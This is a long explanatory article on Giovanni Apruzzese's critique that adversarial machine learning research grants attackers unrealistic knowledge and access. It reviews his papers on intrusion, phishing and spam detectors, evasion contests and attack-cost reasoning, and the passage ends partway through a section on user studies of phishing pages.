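# Giovanni Apruzzese's argument that research on attacks against machine learning assumes unrealistic attackers

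## What does Apruzzese object to in research on attacks against machine learning?

Giovanni Apruzzese has argued since 2019 that much research in adversarial machine learning describes attackers who know more, have more access and worry less about expense than real attackers do. He is an assistant professor at the University of Liechtenstein who specialises in network security and phishing detection. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning and defences against them. Its first papers date from about 2004, and it grew into a field of several thousand papers after Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network misread it.

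Apruzzese has made the argument in joint papers with different co-authors. The best-known version is in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, which he wrote with Hyrum Anderson of the security company Robust Intelligence, Savino Dambra and Kevin Roundy of the Norton Research Group, David Freeman of Meta and Fabio Pierazzi of King's College London. They posted it in December 2022 and presented it at a conference in February 2023, so most people date it to 2023.

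### Adversarial examples, gradients and threat models

Someone can change the pixels of a cat photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice and cause an image classifier that had labelled it correctly to label it "dog". The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) recount a result of this kind by Szegedy in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

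An appendix to the 2023 paper gives the formal definition. Let M be a trained model that takes inputs from a vector space V (for the photograph, lists of pixel values) and returns labels from a set L. An adversarial example is a pair (x, ε), with x and ε both in V, such that:

1. x and x + ε have the same true label, y;
2. M(x) = y;
3. M(x + ε) ≠ y.

Here x is the original input and ε is the perturbation. The term "adversarial example" also refers to the sum x + ε. Condition 1 rules out painting a dog over the cat, since a changed answer would then be correct. Condition 2 rules out images that the model already misclassified without the perturbation. No condition requires ε to be small. Its size matters when a person will look at the input, but nobody inspects a program's bytes before they reach a malware detector, so an attacker can make large changes to the program as long as they are physically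 possible.

Finding a suitable ε is an optimisation problem, which gradient-based attacks solve with calculus. The attacker chooses a loss function, whose value grows as the model's scores move away from the correct label. The derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel shows whether to brighten or darken that pixel, and how much the change will affect the loss. The attacker shifts all the pixels slightly in the harmful direction, computes the derivatives again, and repeats until the label changes. Computing the derivatives exactly requires the model's internal parameters. Without them, the attacker must build a substitute model that behaves similarly, or estimate the derivatives by sending the real model many inputs and observing its outputs. Some models, such as decision trees, have no gradient to follow.

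Whether anyone could mount such an attack depends on the threat model, a description of the attacker that by convention has four parts. The goal is what the attacker wants, for instance to get spam past a filter or to steal the model. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the training data, the learning algorithm and the features, which are the numbers the model receives. Capabilities are what the attacker can do, such as submitting inputs, reading outputs or tampering with training data. The strategy is how the attacker uses knowledge and capabilities to reach the goal. One strategy, following a gradient, requires particular knowledge and capabilities. Researchers usually describe knowledge as "white-box", "grey-box" or "black-box", but they use these words inconsistently, so Apruzzese and colleagues recommend saying perfect, limited or zero knowledge, and naming the component it applies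 to.

### The four claims

The objection contains four claims, and one can accept some of them and reject others.

Apruzzese's oldest objection is that researchers grant attackers too much knowledge and access. Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019) observed in *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning* that most work on image recognition assumes complete knowledge and complete capability. They called this unrealistic in cybersecurity because detectors sit behind several layers of defence, and because an attacker who got through those layers and could modify the detector would no longer need adversarial examples. The second reason is a good argument against assuming complete capability, but a much weaker one against assuming complete knowledge, since someone who obtains a copy of a detector learns how it works without gaining any control over the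 one in use.

In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021), Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues discuss software that watches a network's traffic for signs of attack. They criticise researchers who assume that an attacker knows everything about such a detector, or can test it with any number of inputs unnoticed. They divide the attacker's power into five elements and judge how hard each would be to obtain.

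Apruzzese also objects, mainly in the 2023 paper, that researchers test a model in isolation, while a real attacker faces a whole system. In a deployed product, the input first goes through preprocessing, and the model's output may pass to rules, other models or human reviewers. Some inputs never reach a model. For example, an intrusion detector may send traffic that matches a known attack signature down a separate route. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want a threat model to state the attacker's position in relation to every component. They count an attacker who knows everything about the model but nothing about the preprocessing as having only limited knowledge of the system. They also single out invisible systems, whose output the attacker cannot directly observe.

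A researcher who tests only the model can overrate one danger and miss another, because every other component of the system is both an obstacle to attackers and a target. The 2023 paper cites an attack on image scaling by Xiao and colleagues, who prepared pictures that turn into different pictures when the system resizes them. The attack succeeds even though the model labels the resized picture correctly.

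In the same paper, Apruzzese and colleagues argue that every threat model should assess the costs to both attacker and defender. The likelihood of an attack depends on how its likely benefit to the attacker compares with its cost. The defender combines that likelihood with the damage the attack would do to estimate the risk, then compares the risk with the cost of a countermeasure. By this reasoning, an attack that wrecks a model in the laboratory may not be worth defending against if few people would pay to carry it out. The costs should include human time and expertise, which researchers seldom count.

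The attacker's gains also do not mirror the defender's losses. Suppose a company sells a malware detector to a customer, and an attacker evades it and extorts a ransom from the customer. The customer loses the ransom, but the company may lose almost nothing, because its contract excludes liability or its insurer pays. The company, not the customer, decides whether to develop a better defence.

The remaining objection is about what the attacker modifies, and the 2021 paper discusses it at the greatest length. Suppose a detector looks at the duration of each network connection. In an experiment, a researcher can enter a larger number in the table of features, but an attacker has to rewrite the malware to pause during communication, which makes the connection last longer. Apruzzese and colleagues call the first a feature-space attack and the second a problem-space attack. They argue that an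 attacker could realistically carry out a feature-space attack only by taking over the component that converts traffic into features. Edited features may also describe traffic that cannot exist, such as a TCP packet larger than 64 kilobytes.

The point holds even for an attacker with perfect knowledge, who still has to produce the traffic. It is probably weaker for a service that accepts uploaded pictures, since the attacker sets the pixels there. The 2023 paper briefly repeats that no one should assume an attacker can feed arbitrary inputs to a model unless that is possible in reality.

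### How the position developed

Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain and Princeton made a similar complaint before Apruzzese. They wrote in 2018 that papers on defences against adversarial examples had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unconnected to any specific security concern. They asked anyone who studies such a game for security reasons to give at least one convincing case in which its rules apply. One of their own cases is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers also want the stream to get through and will tolerate visible changes.

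The 2023 paper calls this work perhaps its closest relative, but notes that Gilmer and colleagues concentrate on computer vision and deep learning and discuss papers from before 2018, when companies had deployed less machine learning. The two also differ in their main complaint, though the 2023 paper doesn't spell this out. Gilmer and colleagues object mainly that researchers restrict the attacker too much, by insisting on imperceptible changes when the boxing pirate has no reason to keep changes imperceptible, whereas Apruzzese objects mainly that researchers give the attacker too much power. These complaints are compatible, since a model attacker can be too restricted in one respect and too powerful in another. Gilmer and colleagues also exempted some existing work on spam, malware and intrusion detection, the last of which is the field where Apruzzese began.

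Apruzzese's 2019 paper, written at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia for CyCon, a NATO-backed conference on cyber conflict, has only one paragraph on whether attackers are realistic. In the abstract, Apruzzese and colleagues describe modern attacks on detectors as highly effective. Their 2021 paper is entirely about the attacker's realism. In its table of published attacks, they list the 2019 paper as a poisoning attack (one that tampers with training data) whose attacker can read and write the training data and alters features directly. They rate both assumptions as unrealistic.

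*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* grew out of a seminar on the security of machine learning, held on 10–15 July 2022 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, according to the slides for the paper (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). Kathrin Grosse, then at the University of Cagliari, opened with a survey of people who work with machine learning in industry. She summed up their attitude to defending their models in the question "Why do so?" Attendees from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese had a call with Pierazzi on 22 July, and the question that followed was whether real attackers compute gradients.

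In the seminar report, *Security of Machine Learning* by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, Grosse's abstract is less one-sided than the slides suggest. A third of the people in her interview study expressed concern, and she had found instances of both evasion and poisoning in practice, though neither seemed frequent. Apruzzese's own talk was about superficial peer review and the constant reuse of benchmark datasets, not attackers. He said that top security conferences had rejected one of his papers four times. That paper, on 5G networks, describes a "myopic" attacker who controls a phone and can see changes in how the network responds, but never the model's predictions.

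His working group with Antonio Emanuele Cinà, Katerina Mitrokotsa and Vitaly Shmatikov came closer to the later argument, concluding that practitioners ignore the research because researchers make simplistic assumptions and test mostly on benchmarks such as MNIST and CIFAR, two standard collections of small images. The group blamed much of this on incentives. Getting permission to study a commercial system can take months, and once the company fixes the flaw, no one can reproduce the attack, so the paper attracts few citations.

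Another group, which included Freeman and Roundy, discussed the resources an attack requires. It agreed that the number of queries, or inputs sent to a system to see its answers, would be a useful measure in most scenarios, and that other resources were hard to quantify and best left out unless essential. By December Freeman and Roundy had co-written a paper arguing that query counts alone hide the time and expertise an attack takes. The two positions differ, though more in emphasis than in substance. Even so, the paper's six authors credit most of their positions to discussions at the seminar, which five of them attended, and Dagstuhl's *Security of Machine Learning* page lists the paper among the event's impacts.

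Apruzzese presented it on 8 February 2023 in Raleigh, North Carolina, at the first IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). Grosse's *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that research is "often too generous with the attacker".

Apruzzese presents the subject differently to general audiences. In an undated seminar abstract for the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, he lists adversarial examples among the security problems that still have no effective solution, and he mentions none of the four claims. He evidently regards the weakness as real, but he objects to how researchers imagine the attackers who would exploit it.

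### What the 2023 paper concedes

The paper's title is blunter than its text. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences and state that each is individually correct. They say it is legitimate to build a single image classifier and attack it, but they criticize the field's general direction because it leaves blind spots. In the SaTML slides, they say twice that the findings of all these papers remain significant.

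They also call it appropriate, from a research perspective, to assume attackers with perfect knowledge who can break any system. In practice, though, they say testing is expensive and a company can reasonably deal with common threats first. This position is much milder than that of the 2019 paper, which called the assumption of complete knowledge unrealistic in security. The complaint is now about priorities, and partly about peer review. They accepted a reviewer's warning against defences that work only because the attacker does not know what the defender is doing, but thought it unfair to reject a paper merely because its attacker lacks perfect knowledge.

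They also do not recommend making the attacker as weak as possible. An attacker who knows little and can do little, but still carries out a sophisticated strategy, may be just as implausible if something simpler would have reached the same goal.

The authors concede in their conclusion that "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients" and add that no one can prove it yet. An attacker may have distorted the logo on a phishing page by calculation or by a lucky guess, and the authors see no way to be certain without asking the attacker. They therefore call for better methods of investigating incidents. Until such methods exist, the claim in the title rests on how few cases are known, and investigators might have failed to recognise some of the cases they saw.

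## How much can a real attacker know, and what do papers assume?

In their 2021 paper on network intrusion detectors, Apruzzese and colleagues try to work out what a real attacker could obtain. Their attacker already controls at least one computer inside an organisation's network and wants to spread further without setting off the detector. Many such detectors analyse flow records, which summarise each connection with features such as its duration and the number of bytes sent, rather than the content of messages, which is often encrypted. Apruzzese and colleagues assess how much power the attacker has over five things: the training data, the detection model, the feature set, the detector's answers and the depth at which the attacker makes changes.

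### The five powers

An attacker who can read a detector's training data can train a similar detector, and one who can change the data can poison it. An organisation that builds its own detector normally keeps the data on a restricted machine. If a vendor trained the detector, the attacker would have to break into the vendor's systems. This is unlikely, but an attacker who succeeded could attack every customer.

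Some detectors periodically retrain on recent traffic, so an attacker inside the network can also try to add to the training set indirectly, by sending traffic that might be included. The authors call this unfeasible because an attacker who cannot read the training set never knows whether the traffic got in. That conclusion seems hasty, because although the uncertainty makes the method unreliable, an attacker who is already inside may lose little by trying.

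The detection model is also hard to reach, because it runs on a machine that few devices can contact and only administrators can log into. Even an attacker who gets onto that machine may find a commercial product with unreadable code, or an in-house detector whose source code is stored elsewhere.

Features are the easiest part for an attacker to learn about, because an expert can guess many of them. These detectors all analyse network traffic and their feature lists overlap, so any one of them probably uses duration and byte counts. The complete list is much harder to get, partly because some software computes extra features just before classification. The authors consider it unlikely that an attacker would know nothing about the features.

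The fourth power is oracle access, the ability to send inputs and see the detector's answers. Every query means more suspicious traffic, which other defences may notice, so a careful attacker has to spread the queries over days or weeks. The answers are also hard to see, since the detector sends its alerts to an administrator. The authors find three ways round this:

- The detector may be linked to a system that blocks traffic automatically, in which case the attacker can check which connections get through.
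- The attacker may break into the detector's logs or console.
- The attacker may buy the same commercial product and experiment on it in private, after finding out which product the target uses and imitating its network.

*SoK* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023) reviews 98 publications on attacks against intrusion detectors and mentions a cruder kind of feedback, in which the attacker learns that an input got past the detector if the whole cyberattack succeeds. Each attempt gives one yes-or-no answer, which is very little for a method that estimates gradients from many answers.

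The last power, manipulation depth, distinguishes problem-space attacks from feature-space attacks. An attacker who doesn't control the detector can change only the traffic.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that in the most realistic attacks, the attacker alters real traffic, guesses some of the features, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data. An attacker of average skill could do this with few resources. They add that every other combination is possible but takes more resources. They based this ranking on reasoning about how organisations usually install detectors, and did not measure how often attackers obtain each power.

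elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, agree that queries are impractical because outsiders cannot see the detector's output. They consider two kinds of attack more practical. The attacker can make blind changes to the traffic, with inconsistent results, or train a substitute model on similar data, compute an attack against the substitute and hope that it also works on the real detector. An attacker of the second kind does compute gradients, without touching the target until the end.

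### How the model grades published attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues applied the model to nearly forty attacks published up to March 2021 and discussed three in detail. They consider the one by Aiken and Scott-Hayward (2019) the most realistic, in which the attacker alters the contents of malicious packets and knows only some of the detector's features. Even this attack reduced the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%.

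Wu and colleagues (2019) used a program that adds junk data to a botnet's packets and learns from the detector's output. The altered traffic escaped detection in almost 80% of cases after a few dozen queries. Apruzzese and colleagues call this attack realistic but less feasible, because the attacker has to buy the detector or find a blocking system that reveals its decisions. They think so few queries would probably not prompt anyone to investigate.

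Apruzzese and colleagues judge the third attack unrealistic because the attacker can both read and write the detector's training data. Li and colleagues (2018) added samples to that data and cut the detector's accuracy from over 95% to nearly 50%. Apruzzese and colleagues also object that the attacker knows all the features, although their own table says the attacker knows only some of them. The access to training data is enough to support their verdict without this objection.

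Apruzzese's own 2019 poisoning study fails the 2021 model for the same reasons as Li's and gets the same marks in every column except the dataset. The researchers did not check in either study that the edited samples still described working attacks.

The authors compare this with a case from outside intrusion detection. In 2016 Liang and colleagues attacked the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser. The filter ran on the user's own machine, so anyone could build as many web pages as they liked and open each one to see whether the browser raised a warning. They started with no knowledge of the model or its features. They worked out the algorithm, its parameters and the most important features, then disguised a phishing page so that its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

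The Chrome case shows that the five powers are not independent, since unlimited queries gave the attackers knowledge of both the model and the features. It also limits the 2021 conclusions, which hold for a detector on a guarded server but may fail for one that a company ships to its users.

### Edited features and impossible traffic

Only five of the attacks in the 2021 table alter real traffic. The rest edit features. Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Networks*, the paper on 5G mentioned earlier, express the difference in symbols. Let x be the real traffic, F(x) the features computed from it, M the model and ε the attacker's change. In simplified notation, the attacks succeed if:

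- **Feature space:** M(F(x) + ε) ≠ M(F(x))
- **Problem space:** M(F(x + ε)) ≠ M(F(x))

In the problem space, the attacker changes the traffic before the software computes the features, and so can obtain only feature values that some real traffic would produce.

Suppose a flow record shows six packets and 900 bytes, and a researcher finds that changing the byte total to 100 stops the model from raising an alert. Every TCP/IP packet has at least 40 bytes of headers, 20 for each protocol, so six packets contain at least 240 bytes even without any content. If the total includes headers, no traffic could produce the edited record. A real attacker could easily raise the total by padding the packets, but could lower it only by removing content that the malware may need.

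Traffic can also be possible but useless to the attacker. Vitorino and colleagues give the example of Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. The server in their example closes any connection that stays silent for 30 seconds. They consider three edited records, each of which might fool a model:

| Shortest gap between packets | Longest gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
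| 22 seconds | 28 seconds | The attack works |
| 18 seconds | 32 seconds | The server closes the connection, so the attack fails |
| 26 seconds | 24 seconds | No such traffic can exist |

The second record lacks what they call coherence, and the third lacks what they call validity. They think five of the 26 attack methods they list could respect the constraints of a network.

An attacker has almost no control over some features. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) distinguishes features that attackers can change with padding or delays from those they cannot change without breaking the attack, such as the destination address. The average size of the packets the server sends back is also very hard to influence.

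Impossible examples can harm defenders as well as mislead researchers. A common defence is to train the detector on adversarial examples, but Vitorino and colleagues warn that a detector trained on unrealistic ones learns patterns that never appear in real traffic.

### What SpacePhish found about cheap attacks

In 2020, Fabio Pierazzi (later a co-author of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*) and his colleagues argued that feature-space experiments are unreliable because an edited record may not correspond to any real object. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan partly disagree in *SpacePhish* (2022), which studies detectors of phishing websites and defines an "evasion space", the set of places where an attacker could introduce a change.

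An attacker can make a detector record a shorter length for a 40-character web address in three ways. In the website space, the attacker shortens the address itself. In the preprocessing space, the attacker tampers with the software that measures the address, so that it records 20. In the machine learning space, the attacker overwrites the finished record after all consistency checks, and can even enter a length of 0. Each method requires deeper access to the detector and more resources than the one before.

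On this view, an edited feature is realistic if the attacker can write to the place where the edit happens, and the authors say this validates all earlier feature-space experiments on phishing detectors. That validation is rather formal because, as Apruzzese himself argues, an attacker who controls a detector no longer needs to fool its model. In one *SpacePhish* example, the attacker plants a hidden rule that makes the software report a particular address as short. Someone who could do that could probably also plant a rule that lets the page through. The authors accept that such attacks require substantial resources and are unlikely in ordinary phishing.

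To compare the options directly, they built 18 detectors, one for each combination of two collections of web pages, three learning algorithms and three feature sets (35 features of the address, 22 of the page's HTML code, or all 57). They tested each detector against 12 attacks and repeated the experiment 50 times with different random samples.

The easiest attacks need about a dozen lines of code and no queries. The attacker guesses that the detector checks the length of the address and the balance between internal and external links, because phishing pages often link mainly to the site they imitate. The attacker therefore uses a link-shortening service and, in one version, adds invisible links to pages on the same site.

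When the attacker made both kinds of change, detection fell in five of the six detectors that used all 57 features. In the δPhish collection, logistic regression, the simplest algorithm, caught 36% of the phishing pages, down from 86%. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a neural network each fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. In the other collection, Zenodo, logistic regression again did badly and the neural network lost a little, while the random forest showed no statistically significant change (p = 0.22). The paper calls that random forest immune, though the test shows only that no clear effect was found. The abstract puts the damage at 3–10%, which understates the worst cases.

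Some attacks made phishing pages easier to detect, and an attacker who gets no feedback would not know this. One random forest that used only the pages' addresses detected 56% of the original δPhish pages and about 84% of the altered ones.

Attacks that overwrote finished features did far more damage than attacks that changed the page or the preprocessing. In δPhish, all three detectors that used only HTML features failed against the first kind but held up significantly better against the others. This is good evidence for Apruzzese's complaint, because the researchers started from the same phishing pages each time. However, carefully constrained feature edits sometimes had much the same effect as changes to real pages, so a feature-space experiment can be a fair substitute if it keeps to such constraints.

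Apruzzese and colleagues opened their conference talk on the study by asking whether anyone had ever read a paper about an attack that was 3% effective. They argue that such attacks matter because phishers create thousands of websites a day, so even a 1% difference can let some of them through.

*Wild Networks* applies similar reasoning to 5G, where operators are expected to use machine learning to divide capacity among devices. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that the usual threat models amount to assuming a full security breach, because the model, its training data and its output are all inside the operator's network. Their "myopic" attacker needs only a subscription and a device. The attacker manipulates what the device sends, trying to worsen the network's decisions so that the operator breaks its service agreements and owes penalties.

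They tested this on six applications, attacking some during training and others in use. The attacks degraded performance, though less than conventional attacks, which assume a less realistic attacker with more access. Researchers had no access to 5G equipment with machine learning, so the targets were still hypothetical, and the tests used prototypes and public data.

### What 88 conference papers assumed

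For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed papers from the 2019 to 2021 editions of the four leading computer security conferences: CCS, USENIX Security, NDSS and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. From 1,549 papers, they picked out 131 that seemed relevant and kept 88, after excluding work on federated learning (training spread across many devices), secure computation and general analyses without an original attack or defence. Two of them read each paper independently, answered 12 questions about it and compared notes.

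They found that 89% of the papers considered only deep learning, although companies also use simpler methods. Most of the papers (63%) ran their tests on images, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. The share using images fell, though, from over 75% in 2019 to about half in 2021.

Nearly 80% of the papers tested a single model without building any other part of a system, and this share was stable over the three years. About 20% tested something deployed in the real world, but a stricter count would be lower, because this one includes widely used ready-made models such as the object detector YOLO. None of the real systems was invisible to the attacker. The authors attribute this to confidentiality agreements.

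These figures support the complaint about isolated models much better than the one about excessive knowledge. The authors recorded the weakest attacker in each paper, and in their table more than half of the 88 papers include one who knows nothing about the model's parameters. Many of these attackers can still see the model's probability scores, so they have oracle access, which is hard to obtain against an intrusion detector according to the 2021 model. The authors declined to draw trends from this part of the table because the papers' threat models differed too much.

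Papers are even harder to compare because they use the same terms for different attackers. Co and colleagues (2019) define a "white-box" attacker as one who knows the model and its training data. Shan and colleagues (2020) use the term for an attacker who knows the model but has no access to the training data, which Hui and colleagues (2021) call "gray-box". Co and colleagues give their "black-box" attacker no substitute data, while Suya and colleagues (2020) give theirs models already trained for the same task. Results against a "black-box" attacker can therefore involve quite different levels of difficulty.

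The review covers 2019 to 2021. In a draft dated March 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy examined attacks published from 2022 onwards, but only for intrusion detection. Some of the attacks looked practical, but they still found a significant gap between research and practice. They also found that regularly retraining a detector on new data, even without adversarial examples, could make gradient-based attacks less effective. Researchers who attack a fixed model may miss this effect.

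The first recommendation in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is that a threat model cover every component of a system. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to replace the vague word "access" with read, write or query access, and to name the component each time. Researchers should also say what the attacker sees, since a label alone reveals less than a full list of scores. If the attacker can tamper with training data, the threat model should cover the parts of the system that collect it. For the low-effort attacks in *SpacePhish*, the threat model would specify that the attacker controls the web page, guesses two of the 57 features, can neither read nor write to the preprocessing or the model, and never sees the verdict.

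Outside researchers can rarely write such a statement about a commercial product, because companies seldom reveal what components they use. The authors acknowledge this and suggest that companies publish at least rough diagrams of their systems, as the authors do for Facebook's layered defences against spam.

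## How do attackers evade deployed systems, and what does it cost them?

Apruzzese and colleagues report that a spammer on Facebook has to get past four layers of defence. Researchers who attack spam filters usually assume instead that a single model reads a post and blocks or allows it, and that the author sees the result at once.

### Facebook's four layers

The automation layer detects bots and scripts, whether or not they have logged in. Posting requires an account, and most abuse comes from fake or hijacked ones, so the access layer checks whether the user obtained access legitimately. The activity layer analyses behaviour, such as how fast an account acts and how it interacts with other users. Only the application layer examines the content itself, using deep learning models that detect nudity, hate speech and similar violations. Researchers usually attack these models. If the other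 layers work well, most violations that reach the models are small and come from real users.

An attack that estimates gradients from a model's answers needs many queries, and the automation layer blocks rapid, repeated ones. The answers would also be of little use, because a blocked spammer cannot tell which layer acted and so does not know whether to change the picture, the account or the pace of posting. Another component determines the response, which may be a ban, a deleted post, a CAPTCHA (a test that separates people from bots) or no action for now. The layers also share information, so a slightly suspicious account may get a lower posting limit even if no layer blocks it. The same post can get different responses at different times, so a spammer who makes a small change and gets a new response cannot be sure that the change caused it.

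A reviewer of the 2023 paper objected that a spammer who uploads a picture does much the same thing as millions of ordinary users. Apruzzese and colleagues replied that a single spam post earns very little, so professional spammers have to post in bulk, which exposes them. A patient spammer who imitates an ordinary user is harder to catch, but the researchers expect few people to put in so much effort for so little money.

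That reply works for spam, but less well for attackers who would find even one successful post valuable. The case study also describes a design without giving figures for how many attackers each layer stops. An attacker can compute gradients on a substitute model without querying Facebook, although the finished post would still have to get through the real layers.

### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

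To find out what attackers do in practice, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports about AI failures. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a keyword search misses incidents described in other words, and attacks that go unnoticed are never reported.

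They then obtained data from a security company whose detector compares web pages with those of well-known brands. It uses several image models, for example to recognise logos and find login forms, and gives each page a phishing score. It blocks or allows most pages automatically and refers uncertain cases to human analysts. The researchers studied only the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain.

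Two of the authors checked the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after inspecting about 4,600. They rejected the others as merely unlike the detector's training data, for instance because a brand had a new logo.

Among the 100 pages, the most common tactics were altering the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left out the company's name. The counts for all tactics add up to 147, so some pages used more than one. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades, and none of them requires computing a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues have published the 100 screenshots, so anyone can check how they classified them.

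The sample cannot rule out gradient-based attacks, because it contains only pages the detector was unsure about, which Apruzzese and colleagues described in their conference talk as "close to the decision boundary". A successful optimised attack could well make the detector confidently classify a page as harmless, and the analysts would never have seen that page.

Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe a detector that works this way at a company they call Sigma, which may or may not be the same company. The detector marks pages with high scores as phishing, lets pages with low scores through as benign, and sends only the pages in between to an analyst.

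The researchers also selected the pages by eye, so they could easily have missed a phishing page whose pixels an attacker had changed by amounts too small to see. The study does show that real phishers use simple tricks and that these tricks can make a commercial detector less certain.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) assembled 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023, without limiting the set to uncertain pages. They tested seven image-comparison models from published research and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Six of the models missed an average of 38.6% of the pages that imitated brands the models had learned.

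Some phishers used simple tactics, such as removing a logo or changing its colours. Others imitated legitimate logos or exploited the way a detector processes a page, for example by leaving out the login form it checks for. Exploiting how a detector processes a page fits Apruzzese's complaint that researchers study models in isolation.

However, the phishers behind these pages may not have been trying to fool these particular models, and some pages probably evaded detection without any trick. When Ji and colleagues gave one of the models, Phishpedia, newer versions of the brands' logos, its detection rate rose from 74% to 88%. The larger sample fixes only one of the 2023 study's two weaknesses, because inspection by hand would still miss invisible changes.

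### The contests

To study how much work evasion tactics take, Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a contest held in August and September 2021. Contestants received the code of ten phishing pages and had to change it to get them past seven detectors without altering how the pages looked in a browser. They could see the phishing probability that each detector assigned, and the number of queries broke ties. Four teams achieved a perfect score.

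| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission | How the team worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 | Two people using expert knowledge |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 | Unpublished |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 | One person using expert knowledge |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries, and the automated one used 31 times as many. But the winners may have spent more human time. One person finished within 12 days, while the two winners, who worked for the security company Kaspersky, had up to 42 days. That is at most 84 person-days, or seven times as many, although the figure in the paper is eight.

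Nobody outside the winning team knows how long its two members worked. If they began around the time of their first submission, they spent about 24 person-days, only twice as much as the solo contestant. Even the 12 days are calendar time and may include days off.

The public leaderboard also influenced the result. From day 12 everyone knew that 608 queries were enough, so later teams had a target to beat. The winners wrote that they had considered building a copy of the detectors, a standard research method that takes many queries, but changed their minds when they saw that the leader had needed only 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account because the score of 343 appeared just seven hours before the winners submitted nine successful pages.

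If the winners did consider copying the detectors, their account fits poorly with the paper's title, because two professionals thought first of a method from the research literature and gave it up because the contest penalised queries. A real phisher has the same reason to avoid it only where queries are expensive or likely to attract attention. The contest is much better evidence for the more modest claim that counting queries doesn't measure the time and expertise an attack takes.

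In a similar malware contest in 2020, the winning defence stopped 77% of the samples that attackers submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past every detector, using techniques they described as known and simple.

### Weighing the cost of an attack

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend a cost assessment in which more profitable attacks are more likely, and a defence is worth its cost only if the attack's risk (likelihood × damage) is high enough. Their diagrams use only "high" and "low", but the reasoning is easy to express in numbers.

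Suppose a phisher plans a campaign of 1,000 pages and can either blur the logos or pay a specialist to optimise the pages against the detector. Each page that gets through earns the phisher $10 and costs the detector's maker $5 in complaints and lost customers. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Cheap trick | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that get through | 200 | 600 |
| Phisher's income | $2,000 | $6,000 |
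| Phisher's cost | $100 | $9,000 |
| Phisher's profit | $1,900 | −$3,000 |
| Campaigns expected per year | 80 | 1 |
| Maker's loss per campaign | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Maker's risk per year | $80,000 | $3,000 |
| Cost of a defence per year | $30,000 | $50,000 |

In a laboratory, the optimised attack would look three times as dangerous as the cheap trick. But attackers would lose money on it, so the maker expects hardly anyone to try it. If each defence works perfectly, the maker saves $50,000 a year by stopping the cheap trick but would lose $47,000 by stopping the optimised attack.

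The outcome depends on whether the phisher has to pay the specialist for each campaign. If the same work serves three campaigns, it costs $3,000 per campaign and leaves a profit of $3,000, which is more than the cheap trick earns. An expensive attack can therefore make sense if the attacker can reuse it or sell it. Anyone who applies the method has to estimate how much reuse or resale to expect, and past incidents may be a poor guide.

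The maker can also lose much less than other people do. In the paper's ransomware example, the customer has to restore its systems even if it refuses to pay and the attacker gains nothing, and a maker that is not liable may earn money by helping.

The same gap can appear in the phishing example. If visitors lost $100 for every page that got through, they would lose $60,000 to one optimised campaign, which is more than the $50,000 cost of the defence. The maker would still save money by not building the defence. Apruzzese and colleagues do mention an opposing incentive, since companies need a good reputation to attract customers.

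Human effort is the hardest cost to estimate. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest measuring how long it takes to write the code for an attack or defence, for example from the dated record of changes to the code, but they admit this is imperfect. According to their conference slides, none of the cost measurements in the 88 papers they reviewed included human effort, and only three papers gave a cost in money.

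### Do evasive pages still deceive people?

A phishing page that gets past a detector still has to deceive a visitor. If a logo blurred to evade the detector makes visitors suspicious, the phisher loses victims. Apruzzese co-wrote two studies of whether pages that evade detectors still deceive people.

Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people screenshots of 18 phishing pages that Sigma's detector had not blocked outright, along with two genuine pages. They advertised the survey on social media as a study of website content, without mentioning phishing. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each screenshot showed a popular brand's page. The phishing pages scored about 4 on average. People who knew the brand were slightly easier to deceive (4.14) than people who did not (3.96).

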